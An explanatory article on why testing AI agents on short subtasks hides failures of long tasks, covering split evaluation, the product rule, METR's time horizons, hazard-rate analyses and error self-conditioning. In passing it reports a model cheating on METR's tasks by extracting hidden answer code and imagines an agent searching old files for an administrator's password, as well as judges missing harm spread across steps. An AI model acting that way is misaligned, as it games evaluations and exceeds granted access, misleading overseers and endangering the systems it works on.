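# Failures of Long Agent Tasks That Tests on Short Subtasks Do Not Show

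## Splitting a long agent task, and what the split removes from view

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools in a loop, observing its surroundings, choosing an action and seeing the result. Agents repair software, operate desktop programs and search the web, and a single task can take hours. Testing agents on such tasks is slow and expensive, so researchers often split a long task into short parts and test the agent on those. Some failures that occur in the long task then never appear in the results.

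The example used throughout is invented. A company has an agent move its customer database to a new system, which takes eight hours. In the opening message, the company lists what to move and tells the agent never to alter billing records.

In each *step*, or turn of the agent's loop, the model reasons, acts (say, by running a database command) and reads the result. The steps from the opening message to the end of the work make up one *episode*, and the *trajectory* is the record of those steps. The *context* is the text the model can read when it chooses its next action. Its length is limited, so by hour eight it may not contain everything from hour one. A *judge*, either a person or another model, decides whether the work was acceptable.

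A researcher could split the eight-hour migration into 32 *subtasks* of fifteen minutes each, such as copying the customer table, converting the dates, and rebuilding the indexes. In a *whole-episode evaluation*, the agent does the entire migration and the judge can use the entire trajectory. In a *split evaluation*, the researcher runs or judges the subtasks separately and infers from the results how the whole migration would go.

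### Why researchers split

Evaluators split long agent tasks mostly because people read slowly. According to *MAADBench* (2026), labelling one dataset of agent runs took about 115 person-minutes per run (35 for a first annotator, then four rounds of checking at 20 minutes each), or $38 at $20 an hour. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026) needed 20 to 30 minutes per run, and they were only reviewing errors that a model had already flagged. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that search the web, a failed run averages 73 messages and 65,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). *SearchAuditor* treats unguided reading as too slow and has a model propose suspicious passages first. Annotators for *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, spent four hours per task and 3,400 hours in all, although that time went into designing the tasks and recording themselves doing them.

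The runs also take money and time. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents extend seven existing software projects, and estimated that one full evaluation costs about $500 with a model such as Claude Opus 4.5. The average run on one project lasted from two hours to almost nineteen, depending on the agent.

Splitting a long migration into subtasks saves time because the subtasks a team tests don't all have to come from the same migration. In the running time of one episode, a team can test one subtask from each of 32 different migrations and get 32 verdicts instead of one. Someone who grades all 32 pieces of a single migration still reads as much as they would have without the split.

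Short subtasks are also easier to judge. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) asked graduate students in computer science to find the step that caused a long run to fail. When two of them labelled the same run, they picked the same step in only 40.3% of cases, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports far better agreement on its own labels (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94), but both annotators reviewed a draft that a model had written, which may have raised their agreement. A fifteen-minute subtask with its own pass-or-fail check avoids much of this disagreement. Scoring each subtask separately also allows partial credit, so an agent that finishes 30 subtasks gets a different score from one that finishes two.

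Research on oversight runs into the same difficulties. An *oversight claim* is a statement that a given method of supervision detects or prevents a given kind of failure. Such a claim can be tested by *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The researcher picks a task at which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts supervise the model without help from the experts, who check at the end how well the supervision worked. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a first small experiment of this type in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants who could chat with an unreliable assistant answered exam and reading questions better than the assistant did alone and better than they did unaided. Both tasks were multiple-choice, and existing answer keys took the place of the experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable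 Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same roles to open-ended software work, where a non-expert cannot fully specify what they want or reliably check what the model produces. For the database migration, the expert would have to judge eight hours of work, so an experimenter may prefer to give them only fifteen minutes of it.

### Running in pieces and judging in pieces

"Splitting" can mean two different operations. In *separate running*, the tester prepares a database as it should look after subtask 18, starts a fresh agent on subtask 19, stops it after 15 minutes and grades the result, so the agent never does the whole migration. In *piecewise judging*, the agent works through all eight hours, but the judge grades the work in pieces, receiving minutes 270 to 285, for example, and giving a verdict before moving on to the next piece.

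Tests of coding agents usually run each task separately. Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChainSWE* that the benchmarks descended from SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real software bugs, give the agent one bug, a clean copy of the code and an empty conversation. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) instead gives the agent one long job at the command line and judges it piecewise, by the share of subtask checks it passes.

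*SWE-Milestone* compares splitting both the run and the grading with splitting only the grading. It divides software development into milestones, which are coherent goals such as adding a feature. In the independent setting, the agent starts every milestone from the official version of the code. In the continuous setting, it builds each milestone on its own earlier work, while the test system copies the code after each milestone and grades the copy in isolation. The score rises when new functions work and falls when old ones break. Scores exceeded 80% in the independent setting, but the best agent reached only 38.03% in the continuous one. Because both settings grade each milestone separately, the gap comes from the difference in how the agents ran.

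### What a cut takes out

Running subtasks separately removes the state that earlier steps left in files and databases. Suppose an agent migrating a database converts customer numbers from text to integers in subtask 4, which strips their leading zeros without raising an error. In subtask 19 it has to match orders to customers, and several thousand orders have no match. A tester who runs subtask 19 separately starts it from a correct database, with the zeros intact, so the agent passes. It also passes subtask 4 if the check only counts rows.

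*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem with the prepared database. An agent can complete a stage correctly but differently from the reference solution. For example, it might store each address in two columns when the prepared database for the next subtask uses one. The agent can then pass both subtasks with solutions that may not fit together in any single run.

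The agent's context can cause a failure even when the database is in order. By minute 300, the prohibition on altering billing records is followed by hours of command output, or the software around the model has replaced the early messages with a summary that omits it. Running the subtasks separately hides the resulting failure whether or not the tester includes the prohibition. If the tester repeats it at the start of every subtask, the agent has always just read it, and if the tester leaves it out, an agent that edits a billing record has broken no rule it was given.

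Jin and colleagues designed *ChainSWE* to pull state and history apart. They assembled 100 chains of three to five related bugs from Python projects and had seven models repair them under three conditions:

| Condition | Code at the start of each bug | Conversation | Bugs repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean state | correct repairs of all earlier bugs | fresh | 58.9% |
| Own state | whatever the agent's earlier repairs left | fresh | 36.5% |
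| Own state and history | whatever the agent's earlier repairs left | carried over | 36.9% |

Nearly all of the loss came with the inherited code. The conversation made hardly any difference on average, although one model, GPT-5.5, did somewhat better with it. This is limited evidence about the effect of history, because a chain has only three bugs and the agent receives a new problem statement for each one. The setup therefore does not test whether an agent working on the third bug still follows an instruction it read before the first. The 58.9% is also higher than it would be for bugs in general, since Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which a separate model had repaired more than half the bugs from clean code.

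Length is harder to define. Peng and colleagues list five quantities that people call the horizon of a task, including the number of actions it requires, the depth of the chain of dependent stages and the duration of the agent's run. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures its "time horizon" by how long a task takes a skilled person. Running subtasks separately shortens the agent's own run, and some events happen only in long runs. Suppose the migration agent's database login expires after four hours. A fifteen-minute test would end before then, so it would not show that the agent, unable to log in, searches the old configuration files for an administrator's password. A tester could stage an expired login in a short test, but would have to think of that possibility first.

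Finally, the split limits what the judge can see. In subtask 6 the agent copies the billing table into a working table, as a backup. In subtask 17 it rounds every amount in the working tables to two decimals, because the new system stores no more than two. In subtask 29 it replaces the originals with the working tables. Each action is defensible, and a judge who reads one quarter-hour at a time will probably pass all three, even though together they alter the billing records. To notice the change, the judge has to consider steps that are hours apart together. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also describes this problem, from the company's own use of a long-running model.

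Judging each piece separately removes only this joint view. The agent still works for the full eight hours on the database it damaged, with its own history in the context. How much of the joint view is lost depends on what the judge receives with each piece. Someone who reads only the transcript of subtask 29 sees one set of tables replace another. A program that compares the billing table with the original after subtask 29 finds the changed amounts, but not the steps that changed them. The copies of the code in *SWE-Milestone* allow the second kind of check. Each milestone comes with more than 6,000 tests of existing behaviour on average, so damage can lower a grade even if the agent did it several milestones earlier.

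Running subtasks separately also gives the agent a plan, because the tester has already put the steps in order. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that planned a database migration and deleted the backup before it had finished transferring the data, leaving no way to recover. If the tester makes the transfer subtask 12 and the deletion subtask 31, the agent cannot make this mistake. Peng and colleagues therefore treat a clean state, a fresh context and a revealed goal as separate interventions, each of which a test should declare. They add that separately started stages may receive more retries and more checking time in total than one continuous run. A high score on subtasks can reflect any of these advantages.

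### Hidden failures and removed failures

Whether a split evaluation is wrong depends on how people use the agent afterwards. A failure is *hidden* if the split evaluation does not show it but it still occurs when the system works on whole tasks. It is *removed* if the system in use splits tasks the same way the test does, so that the conditions for the failure no longer arise.

Whether the split test hides the failure with the lost zeros depends on how the company runs the migration. If the company starts the agent in the morning and collects a finished database in the evening, the test hides the failure. If it instead runs the migration as 32 sessions, and somebody verifies and corrects the database before each new session, then subtask 19 really does start from correct customer numbers, so the test's starting point is accurate.

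Working systems of this second type include *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), in which a managing component writes a contract for one subtask at a time, with a goal, limits and acceptance criteria, and updates its record of the task only with independently verified facts. *OneDayAgent* (2026) also divides a request into subtasks. Later subtasks receive the accumulated state of the task but not the full record of earlier steps.

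The deployment has to match the test on each thing the test removes, and a partial match is easy to mistake for a full one. If the company runs 32 fresh sessions and repeats the billing prohibition in each, the prohibition can no longer drop out of the context. But if each session continues on the database the last one left, the lost zeros are as damaging as before, and a test that started every subtask from a correct database would still hide them. In *ChainSWE*'s middle condition, which has the same structure, fresh agents worked on unrepaired code and repaired 36.5% of bugs rather than 58.9%.

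When splitting a test keeps the judge from seeing the steps together, splitting the working system in exactly the same way does not prevent the failure. The backup, the rounding and the replacement of the tables happen in three different sessions, and the billing records still change unless a check between sessions compares them with the originals.

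## Why subtask success rates do not predict success on the whole task

Suppose a tester has run all 32 subtasks of the database migration separately, and the agent passes each one in 95% of attempts. The company wants to know how often the agent will finish the entire migration, but the tester cannot work this out from the subtask scores alone. Multiplying the 32 rates gives 19%, and the true figure could be much higher or much lower.

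### The product rule and its conditional form

If an agent gets each of n steps right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all n right with probability pⁿ. The longest task it can complete with a success rate of at least s is ln(s)/ln(p) steps, rounded down. For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, ln(s)/ln(p) is 68.97, so an agent that errs on one step in a hundred has less than a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task.

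The rule also magnifies small measurement errors. To finish 90% of migrations, the agent has to pass each subtask 99.7% of the time. At 99%, it would finish only 72% of them. A tester needs at least several hundred runs of a subtask to tell 99% from 99.7%.

Independence is an assumption, and the exact formula does without it:

P(all correct) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(n | 1, …, n−1)

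Here P(3 | 1, 2) is the chance that the agent gets subtask 3 right, given that it got subtasks 1 and 2 right earlier in the same episode. A test from a clean start correctly measures the first factor, because the real migration also begins with an untouched database and an empty context. For subtask 19, the test starts from a prepared database and an empty context, but the factor in the formula depends on how the agent did the first 18 subtasks. The two probabilities may be close, but we can only check by having the agent do those 18 first.

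The calculation also depends on what counts as correct. If the tester multiplies the chances of passing each check, the factor for subtask 19 is lower than its clean-start score, because some of the runs that passed subtask 4 have lost the zeros in their customer numbers. A better check at subtask 4 would have failed those runs.

Agents with the same average pass rate on subtasks can also have very different completion rates on whole tasks, because more tasks have no failures when the failures are concentrated in a few. A team that tests one subtask from each of many different migrations might find a pass rate of 95%. If the agent has a 5% chance of failing each subtask of every migration, it finishes 19% of them. If instead one database in twenty has an old format that the agent cannot read at all, and the agent never fails on the others, it finishes 95%.

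### Thirty steps with clustered errors

The formulas so far give the chance that nothing goes wrong. An agent can also make a mistake, notice it and still finish the task, which is called *recovery*. The following example uses invented numbers.

An agent that has to take 30 steps errs on 3% of first steps and 3% of steps that follow a correct step, but on 40% of steps that follow a wrong one. Part of the difference might come from *self-conditioning*, a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors.

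Suppose an agent takes 30 steps, with a 3% chance of error on each step that rises to 40% right after a mistake. The chance of an error-free run is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. The higher error rate doesn't affect this, because no step in an error-free run follows a mistake. But it raises the average number of errors per run from 0.9 to about 1.4. The extra errors all fall in the 60% of runs that contain at least one error, raising the average in those runs from 1.5 to about 2.3.

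If the agent recovers in 30% of the runs that contain an error, it completes 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60 of its tasks, or about 58%. The product rule, applied to the 3% error rate that a clean-start test would find, predicts 40%, which is too low. Grading every step of complete runs would instead give an average of 1.4 errors in 30 steps, a pass rate of 95.3%, and the product rule would then predict 0.953³⁰, or only 24%. This estimate is worse, even though it comes from real episodes, because it treats clustered errors as if they were spread evenly over all runs.

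The product rule can also overestimate success. Suppose the error rate after a correct step is 3% for the first 15 steps but 6% for the last 15, because the instructions are then far back in the context. A tester who starts every step afresh still measures 3% and predicts that 40% of runs will succeed, but only 25% are free of errors. If the agent never recovers, it completes 25% of its tasks, and if it recovers 30% of the time, it completes about 48%. At a recovery rate of 20%, the forecast of 40% is correct only because ignoring recovery offsets ignoring the rise in the error rate. One successful forecast is therefore weak evidence that the method will work for another agent or a longer task.

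### METR's time horizon

Running whole tasks avoids these calculations. The evaluation organisation METR has done this most systematically, by recording how often agents succeed on tasks of different lengths.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single software actions that take a person between one and thirty seconds, 97 are software tasks of one minute to thirty hours, and most of the rest are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and estimated the time for the others. Each agent then attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to the results:

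success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

In this formula, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The agent's *50% time horizon*, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For OpenAI's o3, h was about 110 minutes. The horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Each task is meant to be a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially divide, so METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

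On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) always succeeded on roughly a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in six runs out of six on only 1.6% of them. The 50% success rate therefore comes in large part from a mix of tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't, rather than from bad luck at some step.

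Measuring horizons became harder during 2026 because the task collection had too few tasks long enough to test the best agents. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In a March note, METR (2026) warned that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis, as fixing one modelling mistake had just lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes this uncertainty to the small number of very long tasks and to their human completion times, which are more often guesses. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

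Cheating is another difficulty. In June, METR (2026) reported that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested in the same setup.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The models did worse where the work required judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

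Long tasks will probably stay scarce, because someone has to build each one and have people attempt it. Anyone studying longer tasks, or reliability far above 50%, therefore has to extrapolate from the shape of the curve.

### Ord's half-life, and his revision

The simplest assumption about that shape is a constant *hazard*, meaning that an agent that hasn't failed yet has the same chance of failing in the next minute at every point in the task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that this fits METR's data about as well as the curve METR uses, with one free parameter instead of two. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks succeeds on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

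Assuming a constant hazard means applying the product rule to minutes of human working time instead of steps, and the assumption can be tested. If it holds, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. He offered the constant hazard as a rough regularity in one set of tasks and did not know whether it would hold for others.

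People succeeded on long tasks more often than a constant hazard would predict. They completed about half of the 90-minute tasks, which would imply a success rate of about 6% on the 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the result may arise because the human data combined people of different ability.

By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind about the agents and concluded that an agent's hazard probably declines as a task goes on. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* cites a reanalysis that fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times. The curve's shape parameter is 1 if the hazard is constant, below 1 if it falls over time and above 1 if it rises. The estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

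Extrapolations from short tests depend heavily on how the hazard changes during a task. If an agent succeeds on 99% of one-minute tasks and its hazard is constant, its 50% horizon is 69 minutes. If the hazard instead declines along a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6, the horizon is about 19 hours. Ord reports that the Weibull curve and METR's own two-parameter curve fit the data almost equally well, but the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length. He calls horizons at 99% reliability "deeply uncertain".

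### Why a horizon curve cannot show that the hazard falls

A curve that suggests a falling hazard can appear even when the hazard does not fall in any task. The curve alone therefore does not show that an agent that has survived the first hours is less likely to fail in the next one.

Suppose an agent faces easy and hard tasks, equally common at every length. For each hour the task would take a human, the agent has a 5% chance of failing if the task is easy and a 50% chance if it is hard. It succeeds on 72.5% of one-hour tasks, 57.6% of two-hour tasks, 49.1% of three-hour tasks and 43.9% of four-hour tasks. The chance of failing in each hour is constant for both kinds of task, but the hourly chance calculated from these averages falls from 27.5% in the first hour to 11% in the fourth, because easy tasks make up a growing share of the successes as tasks get longer.

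Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026) works out its extent in a November preprint, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. In Zhao's model, the hazard has the same shape in every task and is multiplied by that task's difficulty. Zhao proves that a curve of METR's form with steepness β can come from any within-task shape parameter of at least β. With β = 0.8, for instance, the hazard within each task could fall slightly, stay constant or rise steeply, and a suitable mixture of difficulties would produce exactly the same curve. More data of the same kind therefore could not distinguish between these cases.

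Within this model, the hazard must rise if β is above 1, so a curve can sometimes rule out a falling hazard but can never establish one. β is at most 1 whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less. This is generally true of the horizons that Kwa and colleagues reported, where the 50% horizon is four to six times the 80% horizon. The same result applies to Weibull curves, so a fitted shape of 0.6 means only that the shape within tasks is at least 0.6.

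### What repeated runs add

METR's agents attempt each task several times, and the agreement between attempts provides information that the curve does not show. Two attempts at a one-hour task expose the agent to the first hour's hazard twice, while one attempt at a two-hour task exposes it to the first hour's hazard and then the second's. If the hazard is constant, the agent should succeed on both one-hour attempts as often as it succeeds on a single two-hour attempt. It should succeed on the two-hour attempt less often than that if the second hour is more hazardous than the first, and more often if the second hour is less hazardous.

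The comparison still works when some tasks are easy and others hard, as long as the mix is the same at both lengths. In the invented example, two attempts at the same one-hour task both succeed in (0.95² + 0.5²)/2, or 57.6%, of cases, which equals the success rate on two-hour tasks. The test therefore correctly shows a constant hazard, although the curve seemed to show a falling one.

Zhao applied a general version of this test to two public releases of METR's data, which contain 170 and 228 tasks and tens of thousands of runs. No model's 95% interval lay entirely in the range that would indicate a falling hazard. This failure to find a decline is weaker than evidence that there is none.

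For the five most capable models in the older release, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the test indicated a rising hazard. GPT-5 succeeded twice in a row about as often as it succeeded once on tasks 1.2 times as long. Under a constant hazard, those tasks would have to be twice as long. The result was less stable in the newer release, where the test indicated a rising hazard for nine of the ten most capable models in the main analysis, but for none when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on.

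These findings depend on assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm:

- Attempts at the same task must be independent. If attempts launched together share a faulty server, they fail together, and the test mistakes their agreement for a rising hazard. Zhao therefore also compared attempts from different batches, but that doesn't remove a fault common to all batches.
- The mixture of easy and hard tasks must not change with length. Perhaps it does, since METR collected its short and long tasks from different sources.
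- A two-hour task must behave like the first two hours of a longer one. METR never observes one task at several lengths. Without this assumption, the result means only that difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time people need.

Zhao also discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and code, and reports checking the results personally. The central proofs are short and rest on established results in survival analysis, so they are easier to trust than the reanalysis, which involved many choices about which runs to include. So neither Ord's declining hazard nor a rising one has been proven. To settle the question, Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at several points, and planting errors to see whether the agents recover.

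### A study of 23,392 episodes

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) measures how reliability changes with task length. Its 396 tasks cover software engineering, web research and document processing, with 99 tasks in each of four length classes. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in a plain agent loop and three times with an added notepad, for a total of 23,392 completed episodes. The table gives the average success rates in the plain loop.

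| Task length | Time for a person | Success rate | Product rule's prediction | Models below the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | | |
| Medium | 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 62.1% | 6 of 10 |
| Long | 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 45.6% | 2 of 10 |
| Very long | over 120 minutes | 52.1% | | |

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success rates fall faster as tasks get longer than independent errors would explain. They treat medium tasks as twice as long as short ones and long tasks as four times as long. For example, Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so if errors were independent, it would have completed about 0.758⁴, or 33%, of the long ones, but it completed 22.2%. Mistral Nemo completed 12.1% of the medium tasks, compared with a predicted 28.6%.

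The same calculation for all ten models, shown in the last two columns of the table, does not support the conclusion. Six models fall below the prediction on medium-length tasks, one of them by less than a percentage point. Only two fall below it on long tasks, where the average is above the prediction. Many of the differences are also small compared with the confidence intervals, which for most models are between four and ten points either way. The average success rate rises slightly from long to very long tasks, which independent errors at each step cannot explain if longer tasks simply contain more steps of the same kind.

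Tasks that take a person the same amount of time probably differ in how many chances they give an agent to fail, so human working time is a poor substitute for the number of those chances. A document-processing job that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls from an agent, while a software job of the same length needs 15 to 25. The average share of work completed, which gives credit for finished subtasks, fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between short and very long software tasks but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

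Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposed excess of failures to positively correlated errors, but their formula is wrong to have correlation push success below the product rule. If all the steps of a run either succeed together or fail together, errors are as strongly correlated as possible, yet an agent with a 1% error rate per step completes 99% of its tasks at any length. As with the unreadable databases, clustering does not by itself make an error-free run less likely than it would be with independent errors at the same average rate per step.

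They also report that GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of short episodes but in 25% of very long ones, and they interpret this as a sign that agents persist in their errors. The result is at least as consistent with very long tasks being harder from the start, since an agent that never gets past the first subtask has carried nothing over from earlier ones.

Khanal and colleagues make a similar mistake in their practical advice. They recommend dividing long tasks into short, independent ones, and estimate that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8%, its rate on very long tasks, to 92.9%, its rate on short ones. But 92.9% is the chance of completing one short piece. If the pieces are independent and all have to succeed, the chance of completing four is 74%, which is already below 79.8%. A two-hour task cut into five-minute pieces has 24 of them, and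 the same calculation gives a predicted success rate of 17%.

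## Errors that later steps inherit

When the migration agent strips the leading zeros from the customer numbers in subtask 4, the error persists in both the customer table and the agent's context, which contains the faulty command and perhaps a remark that the conversion worked. If orders then fail to match customers in subtask 19, the cause could be the table, the context or both.

Two experiments test these routes separately. One gives models a history of earlier answers but no files to damage, and the other gives them a file but no memory of what they did to it.

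### Errors in the context

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a long task made of very easy steps. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The model needs no plan, because the tester supplies the words in order, and no outside knowledge, because the dictionary stays in the context.

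The main test used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. By the product rule, a model that gets 99% of turns right would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate.

Testing lookup and addition separately would not have revealed the models' drop in accuracy over long runs. They stayed nearly perfect when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers. Their accuracy declined when they had to add each new number to a total they kept themselves, and it declined faster when they also had to look the number up.

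One wrong total normally makes all later totals wrong, so Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly. If the true total is 40, the model has written 50, and the next word is worth 7, then 57 counts as correct and 58 as a new error. Even by this lenient measure, accuracy fell as the runs went on.

The decline could come from the growing length of the context or from self-conditioning on the model's earlier errors. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone had an effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Length cannot explain this further drop, because the number of turns was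 the same each time.

Larger models coped better with length but not with errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too got worse as the share of errors in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this follows from how language models learn. Much of their training consists of predicting how a text is likely to continue, and a series of wrong answers is likely to continue with another wrong answer. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, including patterns of wrong answers.

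Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, found a similar effect within single long answers. They had models translate a DNA sequence letter by letter, swapping A with T and C with G. A mistake in one letter doesn't change what the next letter should be, so it can affect the next letter only through the context. They changed some of a model's earlier letters from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, and had it produce a later letter again. Introducing errors lowered its accuracy on the later letter, and correcting errors raised it by a smaller amount. The share of correct letters in the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten. Length had a separate effect, 95% of which appeared within the first 67 letters. The length estimate is weaker evidence than the rest because it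 comes from a statistical adjustment, not an intervention.

A model can also inherit an error more simply, by copying a wrong value from its context and continuing from it. The lenient scoring of the running totals is designed not to count such errors. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured this effect by having Qwen3-8B, a small model, process and number ledger records one at a time. Without interference, the model made no numbering mistakes in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by 10, and in all 20 runs the model went on counting from the wrong number. When every later message began with a reminder of the correct count, the model returned to the right number within two steps, again in all 20 runs.

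In another condition, Serval placed irrelevant text before each record. The chance of a first numbering error was only 0.7% per step, but the model rarely recovered from such an error, so 63% of its lines had a wrong number.

### How far reasoning protects a model

Thinking models, which reason in writing before they answer, showed little self-conditioning in the running-total task. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every answer in the history was wrong as when every answer was correct. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. These models have had further training that rewards correct results, which may weaken their tendency to continue patterns in the context. The test software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models may have handled each turn independently of the earlier ones. In the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues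 inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave models fixed histories in a state-tracking task and varied the reasoning that came before the next command. Qwen3-8B's own reasoning cut its rate of violations from 49% to 6% per attempt. Filler text of the same length did not have this effect. An accurate table of the current state lowered the rate only to 32%, which supports the idea that the model benefited from working out the state itself and not just from seeing it.

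Other remedies worked less well for the running totals. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning. Asking models to recheck their total before each turn helped Gemma3 models at first, but the checking filled their context sooner, and Qwen3's thinking models made mistakes in the checks. Deleting all but the most recent turns did help, because the latest total is the only earlier result the task requires. In the database migration, this would eventually delete the order not to touch billing records.

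Thinking does not fully solve the problem either. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems together with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check these solutions before solving the problem themselves. On a selection of problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, one wrong solution lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18%. GPT-5 went from 88.8% to 88.1%, and it lost no more than about six points on any of the four contests. Telling the open-weight models explicitly that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy. In a number puzzle, the models' new attempts resembled the wrong solution more closely than attempts made without it.

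These results are compatible with the stable accuracy of Qwen3's thinking models on running totals. A model can borrow the approach of a wrong solution to the same problem, whereas a thinking model can apparently calculate a sum without using its earlier answers. An agent that has already tried three times to repair a failing script is in a situation more like the one Cheng and colleagues tested. However, the wrong solutions in their experiment often came from other models, so it measures the effect of errors in the context generally, not only the model's own errors.

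A long chain of dependent steps can also succeed. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model computed MD5, a standard checksum, through 196 dependent tool calls. The paper presents this as evidence against the more pessimistic reading of Sinha and colleagues, although its method made the arithmetic reliable by repeating basic operations and comparing the answers.

Nobody knows how much self-conditioning contributes to agents' failures in practice. Sinha and colleagues read existing notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures in GAIA (research questions), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These estimates are weak evidence, because an agent that repeats a useless search may be imitating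 its own history or may simply not know a better search. Only an experiment that changes the history could distinguish the two.

### Errors in the work product

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) studied the other route in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, using a benchmark called DELEGATE-52. The benchmark contains real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and Python code, with 5 to 10 editing tasks for each document.

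Every task has an instruction and its inverse. In one example, the model splits a charity's ledger into files by type of expense, then merges them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would recover the original ledger. The tester can therefore measure the damage by comparing the document before and after this *round trip*, without writing a reference answer for any of the edits.

For each field, a program splits both versions of the document into parts and scores their similarity from 0 to 100. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40% of the score and the tips 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 grams does. Laban and colleagues wrote these programs because general comparison methods missed too much. Even GPT 5.4's scores, when it was used as a judge, agreed only moderately with the specialised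 ones.

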